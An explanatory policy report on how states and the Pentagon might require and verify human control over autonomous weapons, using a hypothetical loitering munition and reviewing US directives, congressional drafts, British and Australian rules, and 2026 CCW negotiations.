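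MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's initiative to adopt autonomous systems faster. According to the letter, the Pentagon will use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Whether that would protect civilians depends on what counts as performance. An army that counted only destroyed tanks might consider a munition successful even if it also destroyed a few buses.

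### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case, which the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook also recommends, could bring all of this evidence together. The British nuclear industry formally introduced one type, the safety case, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes two ways to diagram an assurance case, both with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

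Several published methods adapt this approach to autonomous systems. Guidance from the University of York (2022) adds steps to an ordinary safety process to deal with autonomy in complex environments, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a template for ethical claims. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), from the defence company Thales, describes a scheme for naval sensors that becomes stricter as people move from in the loop to on the loop. Spayne and colleagues' method is specifically for lethal autonomous weapons, but in 2024 it was still a proposal, which they were checking through interviews with officers, engineers and others.

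The main claim for the loitering munition might be that *a trained commander can foresee, limit and answer for the munition's attacks in open desert and clear weather, by day or night, if it searches an area of at most 5 km by 5 km for at most 40 minutes*. Three further claims would support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon.** It begins a wrong attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, stays in the box and stops on time. | 2,995 engagements without a wrong attack in each of the two conditions; flights with navigation jammed; trials against an opposing force | A decoy that attracts it every time; trials that kept reusing the same few vehicles; software that has changed since |
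| **Operator.** When the link works, operators stop at least 40% of wrong attacks. | A catch rate of 50%, give or take five points, from about 730 errors planted in field exercises | Operators miss the same objects as the software; several warnings arrive together |
| **Command.** Commanders launch only under the approved conditions, know who is in the box and can predict what the munition will attack. | Written predictions checked against results; records of missions that commanders cancelled when conditions changed | Old information about civilians; pressure to launch anyway; exercises in which nobody ever cancelled |

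The enemy may jam the link between the operator and the weapon, so the weapon has to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 without the operator's help. The operator counts only as an extra safeguard, because an argument that depended on the operator would fail whenever contact was lost.

Reviewers have to check the reasoning as well as the evidence. Suppose the munition finds a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. The tank is an armoured vehicle, so the tests would not have counted attacking it as an error. The operator sees a tank and has no time to work out what the crew is doing, and the commander was right that the box contained no civilians. All three supporting claims are true, yet the attack may be unlawful, and nobody foresaw it or had a real chance to stop it. The army would have to add a claim about surrender and find evidence for it, or accept a narrower main claim.

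Small doubts also add up. If reviewers think each supporting claim is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 85%. That figure doesn't account for a possible gap in the argument itself, like the one about surrender. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without asking whether different pieces could fail for the same reason. Here, all three claims might rest on trials that one team designed around the same wrong guess about the enemy.

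*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) notes that assurance cases have worked for traditional systems that had a clearly defined operating environment and human operators to fall back on. A munition in a war may have neither. For autonomous systems, the paper recommends searching systematically for doubts that would defeat an assurance case, including by constructing "countercases". An army could have a second team write the strongest possible case against approval.

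### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the search for meaningful human control is a mistake. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people who are under time pressure and overloaded with information, too little of it reliable, often cannot exercise such control at the moment of attack. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

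One of her examples comes from 1994, when US F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People made every decision, and one government investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In her other example, from 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The planners meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but their maps were faulty and their review missed the error.

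Cummings proposes that people certify an attack at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate under specified conditions. Engineers and the military would separately certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target. For moving or unexpected targets, they would have to prove that it does so significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. She thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already qualify for certification against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon could one day qualify against moving targets, she thinks commanders would be obliged to use it.

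Her examples support the point that a human decision at the last moment is no guarantee. But the embassy bombing went wrong during planning, the stage where she thinks human control is most meaningful. She acknowledges this and replies that accountability for such mistakes is at least clear. Her scheme also fits a Tomahawk better than the loitering munition. Before a Tomahawk is launched, someone can certify that a particular building is a legitimate target, but the loitering munition's commander can certify only a type of vehicle and an area, before anyone knows which vehicles will be there.

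Certification also faces the objection that proof is unachievable. Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors, or how to predict when image-recognition software would misidentify something. Showing that a weapon is better than humans also requires choosing which humans to compare it with. A munition might do better than a pilot who has three seconds to decide, but worse than a drone crew that can watch a vehicle for an hour.

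Her proposal is stricter in one respect than most versions of the evidence requirement. She would put the burden of proof on manufacturers as well as the armed forces, hold both to international standards that did not yet exist, and end the policy that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

When Cummings wrote, she knew of no offensive autonomous weapons in use against moving targets in battle. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded in July 2026 that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had guided itself, because it apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. An abort button or a supervision rule would have no effect on such a weapon after launch, so any human control would have to come from earlier decisions.

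### Instructions written beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests how commanders might make those decisions properly. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for the period when nobody can intervene. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions for which the weapon has assurance, list the missions it may carry out, set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and state who is responsible for what. It would also specify which records the weapon must keep.

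A directive for the munition might authorise attacks on armoured vehicles in the box between 02:00 and 02:40 and forbid any attack within 300 metres of the main road. It might also require the munition to disarm itself if it loses satellite navigation, and name the officer who must check for civilians before launch.

Commanders' preparation matters more than their signature. Devitt proposes that they work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down events that are too fast for people to follow, so that the munition's 12-second warning might last several minutes, and speed up long, uneventful searches. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient had long, well-informed conversations with doctors, and misleading information can undermine it. Similarly, commanders who received only part of the relevant information could not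 be fully responsible for what they signed.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover what later happens. Military plans have the same problem. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She responds that armies can limit what an autonomous system does, and that the system will not depart from the agreed terms.

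The munition can only apply the instructions it has, which may be a disadvantage when they don't quite fit the situation. When a patient's directive doesn't quite fit, a relative or doctor can ask what the patient would have wanted. A commander can also write instructions that the munition has no means of following. For example, an order not to attack a surrendering crew achieves nothing if the sensors cannot distinguish surrender from any other movement around a tank. Before approving a directive, reviewers would need to check every instruction against what the munition can detect.

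Even so, a directive would give reviewers something specific to examine. They could have several commanders write directives for the same mission, fly the munition under each one in an exercise, and see how often it did something the commander had not intended. This would be good evidence for the assurance case's claim about command, which is otherwise the hardest of the three to test. After a wrong attack, investigators could also use the directive to establish whether the commander gave a bad order, the weapon failed to follow a good one, or nobody had thought of the situation.

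### Who should judge the case

The people who know the munition best built it or want to use it, so they have reasons to approve it. According to Spayne and colleagues, senior officers in the Royal Navy called duty holders accept the risks of equipment, and graver risks to life need a more senior officer. This makes it clear who is answerable. But duty holders can approve departures from safety rules for military gain, and the risks they are used to managing fall largely on their own sailors. Nobody in that chain of command represents the people who live near a future battlefield.

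The duty-holder system dates from a 2009 report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He criticised the manufacturer, the Ministry of Defence and the company supposed to provide independent advice. So hiring an outside reviewer is not enough. The reviewers of the munition would need access to the raw trial data, the power to order new trials, enough time and staff, and careers that don't depend on the programme's success. Someone would also have to be obliged to act on their refusal.

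Staffing alone can be a serious obstacle. The Pentagon division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ. The GAO's work shows that a body outside the Pentagon can investigate military AI projects and publish its findings. But the GAO surveyed officials, which is much easier than judging whether a particular weapon's trials were good enough.

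The table above would be very useful to an enemy, because its last column lists ways to make the munition fail. Even the main claim would help, since an enemy who knows that the army has approved the munition only for clear weather will move its tanks in dust. But if the army keeps everything secret, outsiders can't tell a careful assurance case from a bad one, and they have little reason to trust either.

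A state could publish the threshold, the number of live engagements, the number of wrong attacks, the names of the reviewers and whether any of them disagreed. It could keep the details of decoys and sensors secret and show them only to reviewers with security clearance, including some chosen by the legislature rather than the army. This might satisfy many of its own citizens, but foreign governments would have less reason to believe what it published, and checks between states raise further problems. Over time, the reviewers' record would also be evidence of their independence. If they had refused or restricted some weapons that the army badly wanted, their approval of the munition would be easier to believe.

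## What must a state show today before it deploys an autonomous weapon?

No treaty in force requires a state to prove human control before it deploys an autonomous weapon. Most states only have to determine whether the weapon would be lawful to use. Before most offensive autonomous weapons reach the troops, US policy also requires senior officials to verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using them. However, those officials belong to the department that wants the weapon, and their superior can waive the check. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the rules in June 2026.

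### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to review the legality of new weapons. The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, so a state that imported the hypothetical loitering munition would still have to review it. The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

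Perhaps 20 states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure. The true number may be higher, because the protocol doesn't require states to announce one. It also lets each state decide who carries out the review and how much testing it requires.

Reviewers usually ask four questions about a weapon:

- Does a treaty ban it, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers?
- Does it by its nature cause unnecessary suffering?
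- Can its users aim it at a military target and limit its effects?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Reviewers judge the weapon by its normal, expected use and do not have to imagine every possible misuse. The munition would probably do well because it has an ordinary warhead, no treaty bans it, and in open desert its users can direct it at armoured vehicles. Reviewers could approve it for that use without finding out whether an operator can abort an attack within 12 seconds. No general rule makes a weapon unlawful just because nobody can call it off, and armies have long used such missiles.

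Some lawyers think this is too narrow for autonomous weapons. When reviewers assess a rifle, they can leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. The munition does part of its targeting in software, so a poor design may leave its users unable to obey those rules. Careful reviewers would therefore have to ask what a commander can foresee. This argument is persuasive, but under it human control matters only as a means of obeying the law. Reviewers who were satisfied that the munition attacked lawfully in the approved desert could approve it even if people had very little involvement in its attacks. The CCW's members have restated the duty to review new weapons, but that does not settle how much control reviewers should look for.

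### The two American approvals

The current U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. They apply to weapons with or without AI, but not to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

The first step is to classify the weapon. It is *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The loitering munition attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in its search area, so it counts as autonomous. Because it is also an offensive weapon, it needs two senior approvals.

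Three officials must give the first approval before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify seven things:

1. The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment.
2. The weapon will keep to the time, area and other limits that they intend, and will otherwise end the engagement or ask for human input.
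3. The design and the planned way of using it take account of the risks to people and objects that are not targets.
4. The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures.
5. The developers have plans for realistic tests, including tests against possible enemy actions.
6. They have plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

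Much of this concerns intentions, because there may not yet be a finished weapon to test. Developers and independent testers then have to produce the evidence. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy, stays within its limits and is robust enough to minimise failures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

The second approval comes before fielding, which the directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests or exercises. "Deployment" here means fielding. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the approving officials, who must now verify results as well as plans. They check that the weapon, its displays, its doctrine and its training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment and lawful use. They also check that trials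 have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, that someone will monitor changes in its use and surroundings, and that lawyers have completed a full review.

The munition needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Smaller changes still require testing. New software might need only a test, while a move from desert to farmland would probably need new approvals, though officials decide what counts as a substantial change.

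The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never attacks cannot meet those objectives. But "acceptable" could mean one wrong attack in 100 or one in 10,000. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

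### Which requirements are evidence of human judgment

Only some of these requirements produce evidence about people, while others produce evidence about the weapon. A commander needs evidence about the weapon to judge well, but it does not show that the commander will.

| Requirement before fielding | Is it evidence of human judgment? |
|---|---|
| A demonstration that the weapon, displays, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment | Yes, if it measures what operators and commanders actually do |
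| Certification that operators have had training in how to exercise judgment | Partly; it records training, not performance |
| Displays that trained operators can readily understand | Partly; people need them in order to judge, but may still judge badly |
| Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Indirectly; the results help a commander predict what the weapon will do |
| The weapon stops or asks for input when it cannot keep to its limits | Indirectly; it limits attacks that nobody intended |
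| Protection against hacking and tampering | No; it keeps outsiders from taking control |
| A legal review | No, unless the reviewers choose to examine the human role |

The first row comes closest to the evidence requirement. An army could satisfy it with field exercises that include hundreds of planted errors and a comparison of commanders' predictions with the results. A short exercise in which experienced operators supervised one munition on a clear day might also be enough. The directive does not specify which kind of exercise is required, and the three officials decide whether the demonstration was good enough.

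They also have to interpret "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The primer adds that human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

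Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that existing policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Yet the directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly said that it deploys none. The policy can allow such weapons without currently authorising any if none has yet passed the review.

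### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the two senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects;
- supervised weapons that target only objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
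- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the department is supposed to record why each one is exempt from the senior review. The exemptions for defensive weapons are fairly easy to justify. An operator may have seconds to respond to a salvo of rockets, and shooting down the wrong object usually kills nobody unless it is an aircraft, as in the Patriot shoot-downs. Because an aircraft counts as an object, a supervised air-defence system could avoid the senior review even though its targets may have people inside.

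The semi-autonomous exemption is harder to police, because it depends on how the department intends people to use the weapon. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but armed forces classify them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. If so, a change in procedure could turn the Altius into an autonomous weapon with the same hardware. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without approval, so this safeguard depends on commanders in the field following the rules.

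Selecting a group of targets raises a similar problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. An army could similarly allow its commanders to launch the loitering munition only at a column that a drone had already found. The munition might then count as semi-autonomous and need no senior approval, even though it would operate exactly as it did before the reclassification once the column scattered.

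The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior approvals and the accompanying checks in cases of "urgent military need". The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, so the army would formally have to test a munition even if it had a waiver. But the three officials would not have to confirm that the tests were adequate or that anyone had demonstrated human judgment. The clause sets no expiry date and does not require a full review afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Notification could embarrass an official who used waivers carelessly, but it does not stop deployment.

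Projects can also fall short of the rules without a waiver. Before fielding, officials must verify that a weapon's use of AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. KJZZ reported that officials from four of the ten AI projects the Government Accountability Office surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is not a department instruction. The projects included tools as well as weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone has deployed a weapon in breach of the directive.

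### A revision due in September 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary until 3 September, 90 days later, to update the directive and required a review of it every year. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new version, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, but not the public.

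NSPM-11 could lead to either stricter or looser rules. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. *Controllability* means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of this might demand more than the present directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition while the enemy is jamming its link. Under a looser reading, it would be enough to monitor results after each mission and update the software.

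The instruction to revise the directive calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but it does not mention human judgment. Such systems might keep responsibility clear without giving anyone a better chance to prevent a wrong attack. Another part of the memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could matter more for evidence than a new definition of autonomy.

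Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version while at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. An army has a strong interest in weapons that hit their targets, but it has less reason to spend months measuring whether operators can stop a munition from hitting a bus, especially if the munition performs well against tanks.

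### What Congress might require

A president or defense secretary can change the directive, while a law would bind them both. The Senate Armed Services Committee put new rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. As Liang describes them, they would require the Pentagon to:

- allow human operators to supervise the weapon;
- provide a way to intervene or end its use of force, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
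- give the people controlling it adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- test it against specified criteria and put the existing senior review into law.

The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These proposals are more concrete than the directive. The records would be especially useful because, after a wrong attack, investigators could check whether the munition mistook a bus for a tank or correctly identified a tank that it should have left alone. Since the munition destroys itself, it would have to send those records before impact or leave a copy with another aircraft, and jamming would make either difficult.

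A munition with a 12-second warning and an abort button might satisfy the rules on supervision and intervention even if its operators stopped only half of the wrong attacks. The committee's draft relies heavily on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would have the department sort weapons and AI capabilities by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. These categories could finally give "appropriate" a more definite meaning, but the secretary would decide what belongs in each one.

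The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). One passage refers to people's ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a weapon's use of force, but guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a munition with no radio link and argue that intervention was not appropriate for its design. If the final law used such wording, its effect would depend greatly on whether officials required designs to allow intervention or let the design determine whether intervention was required.

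Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the draft does not say what that judgment would look like. Unless the department set a demanding standard for those levels, the ban might prohibit little that the directive now allows.

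The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Its section 1513 would order another update of the directive, to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The directive would then apply to many decision-support systems, which it now leaves out because they are not weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would close an obvious gap, since a hurried officer may approve what such software proposes without checking it.

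Neither version was law in early December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's bill stalled after a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and staff from the two committees began negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that people familiar with the talks expected the final package within days. Its provisions on autonomous weapons were still unknown. If Congress does not pass an act before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the committees start again under Democratic control.

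### Faster approvals and a smaller test office

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The director's office already oversees standards for operational tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether those programmes have met the standard. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress may reject the cut, but if it accepted both the cut and the new duty, the office would have more weapons to examine and much less money. The armed services could do more of the testing themselves, but they are also the future users of the weapons.

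Hegseth has also tried to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. His September 2026 memo allows 10 days for legal reviews and treats delay itself as a risk. In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that the memo was meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy process for buying and fielding such weapons, and that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

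Ten days may be enough for lawyers to read a well-prepared file on a weapon similar to ones they know, but it leaves little time to order new trials if the file is poor. Testers running ten engagements a day could add 100, and even if all of them succeeded, that would rule out only a failure rate above roughly 1 in 34. The deadline matters more because many counter-drone weapons need no senior approval, since they defend bases against incoming objects. Legal review is one of the few checks on these weapons besides testing. Delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking soldiers who have no defence against them. But officials who must justify every delay, and need not justify an approval to the same degree, will tend to approve a weapon when the evidence is unclear, whereas the evidence requirement would make them wait.

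The Pentagon is also building an organisation to spread autonomous weapons across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin initial operations. The command's mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces. It could improve training and collect experience that individual services might keep to themselves. It will also want approvals quickly, and the three officials who grant them may have no new directive to work from.

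### British and Australian rules

Unlike the United States, Britain has no separate approval process for autonomous weapons. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the loitering munition could meet the requirement even if its operator lost contact. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and government lawyers review its new weapons.

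In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on making military AI dependable. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Teams must assess ethical as well as technical risks, designated senior officers are responsible for AI in their part of the ministry, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Its principles include human responsibility and an adequate understanding of the system.

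Unlike the American directive, this approach covers decision-support systems, but it may miss some weapons. A radar-hunting munition that follows simple fixed rules can be autonomous without using anything the ministry would call AI, whereas the American directive applies regardless of the technology that selects the target. JSP 936 could produce good evidence of human control if assessors demanded exercises with realistic errors. However, like the American directive, it sets no general rate at which operators must catch errors and no maximum rate of wrong attacks.

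Australia has published an account of its legal reviews. Its 2019 paper for the CCW also describes a "system of control", with controls at successive stages including design, testing, training, the rules for a mission and the assessment afterwards. This system suits a munition that may lose its communications link better than relying on one operator with an abort button would. But it is harder to test as a whole, because every stage could look adequate and a commander could still launch the weapon into an area full of refugees. The paper sets no pass mark for the stages taken together.

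### Who sees the results

No state is known to routinely publish its findings on autonomous weapons in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Governments usually keep weapons reviews confidential, with some exceptions for simpler weapons. In 1997 W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, published his legal review of a combat shotgun. Readers could assess most of his reasoning without secret data. That would be much harder with a munition whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

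American legislators see more than the public does. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence secretary to send the defence committees a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. NOTUS reports that the Senate committee's draft would also require incident reports and details of AI safety tests. Legislators could then ask how many engagements a munition had completed and how many wrong attacks its operators had failed to stop. People living where the army planned to use the munition would still have to rely on what the committees chose to disclose.

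## Have states agreed to require human control, and could they check each other?

Foreign governments usually know even less about an army's weapons than its own legislators do. An international agreement could give states a common rule and perhaps a way to check one another. On 4 September 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW agreed by consensus, in a report, that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment". The report is not binding and does not require a state to prove anything before deploying a weapon. In November the parties set aside two years to develop an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding.

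### What the December 2025 draft asked of states

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty therefore worked on the same text as governments that did not, and small differences in wording mattered a great deal. The firmest rules in the group's December 2025 draft are prohibitions. One forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as international humanitarian law requires. The draft is softer on human judgement and control, which it describes as "needed" for compliance with the law but says only that states "should" ensure.

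Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes in its *CCW Report* that the chair had also moved human judgement and control from the text's list of existing legal obligations to its points specific to autonomous weapons. This made it easier for a government to treat human control as something new that it had not yet accepted.

The draft also lists steps for states to take "prior to potential deployment". They should:

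- review whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use;
- review later changes that significantly affect how it selects and attacks targets;
- test it, including in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators, so that people understand what it can and cannot do;
- take measures against automation bias and against bias in data.

This is the closest the talks came to requiring evidence, but the draft sets no minimum standard for test results and does not require states to show the results to anyone. A state could simulate the hypothetical loitering munition's flights, train its operators, warn them about automation bias, and then deploy the munition even if the operators stopped only one in ten wrong attacks.

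The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the steps to become legal requirements, as legal reviews already are for parties to Additional Protocol I. It also wanted to delete the word "significant" from the step on later changes, because an army could describe almost any software update as insignificant.

The draft is stricter about what states do after an attack than before one. States "must" have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, but only "should" provide displays that operators can understand. A state would therefore have a firmer duty to investigate why an attack hit civilians than to find out beforehand whether an operator could prevent such an attack.

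The same group had already stated in an earlier report that states must not deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). When it is unclear whether a weapon can comply, the effect of that rule depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### What changed before the report was final

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more texts between the December draft and the final report, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September. The July draft went further than the December one on evidence. It called for testing in realistic and variable environments, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's comments on it in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also included requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability,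 words that do not appear in the December draft.

A state could have tested each of these. Flight trials can measure the munition's predictability and reliability. Traceability would let investigators reconstruct which data and software led to an attack, and explainability would let them learn why the munition misidentified a bus as a tank.

The July draft was also weaker because it no longer limited autonomous weapons to striking military objects. The Red Cross wanted to limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status while a munition is searching for a target.

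On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision that dropped a paragraph from the December version. The paragraph had told states to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, he explains that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had.

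He also softened the paragraph on understanding the weapon. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, states would now ensure only that the weapon *can be* understood. An army could do this by writing a good manual, without ever checking whether anyone had read it, whereas a duty to ensure understanding would give it a reason to test its commanders. Some delegations objected to other terms in the same paragraph because IHL has no agreed definition of them. He kept those terms for now and added an explanation of them.

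Negotiators then had a day and a half left. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or any of the four qualities in the July draft. It also reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Delegates' statements the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, support parts of this account. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute". Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France listed several missing subjects, including the technical characteristics of tests and the review of modified weapons. None of the three specifically mentioned predictability or reliability.

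The delegates' statements are less consistent with another of Human Rights Watch's claims, that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. The chair described the control requirement as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include law other than IHL.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Included | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
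| Making or acquiring weapons that states cannot use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Included | Deleted by the chair on 3 September |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | States "should" prevent significant changes | Included | Missing, according to France |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Included | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch and Panama |

The July entries on mission parameters and ethics come from Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September. Without the rule on mission parameters, the report may contain nothing to discourage a state from deploying a weapon that keeps learning after its trials.

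The provision on legal reviews may have become stronger. The December draft used "should", but shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed the provision among the paragraphs that used "must". According to the United Nations transcript, however, Türkiye accepted "must" only to the extent of each state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the stronger word adds no duty.

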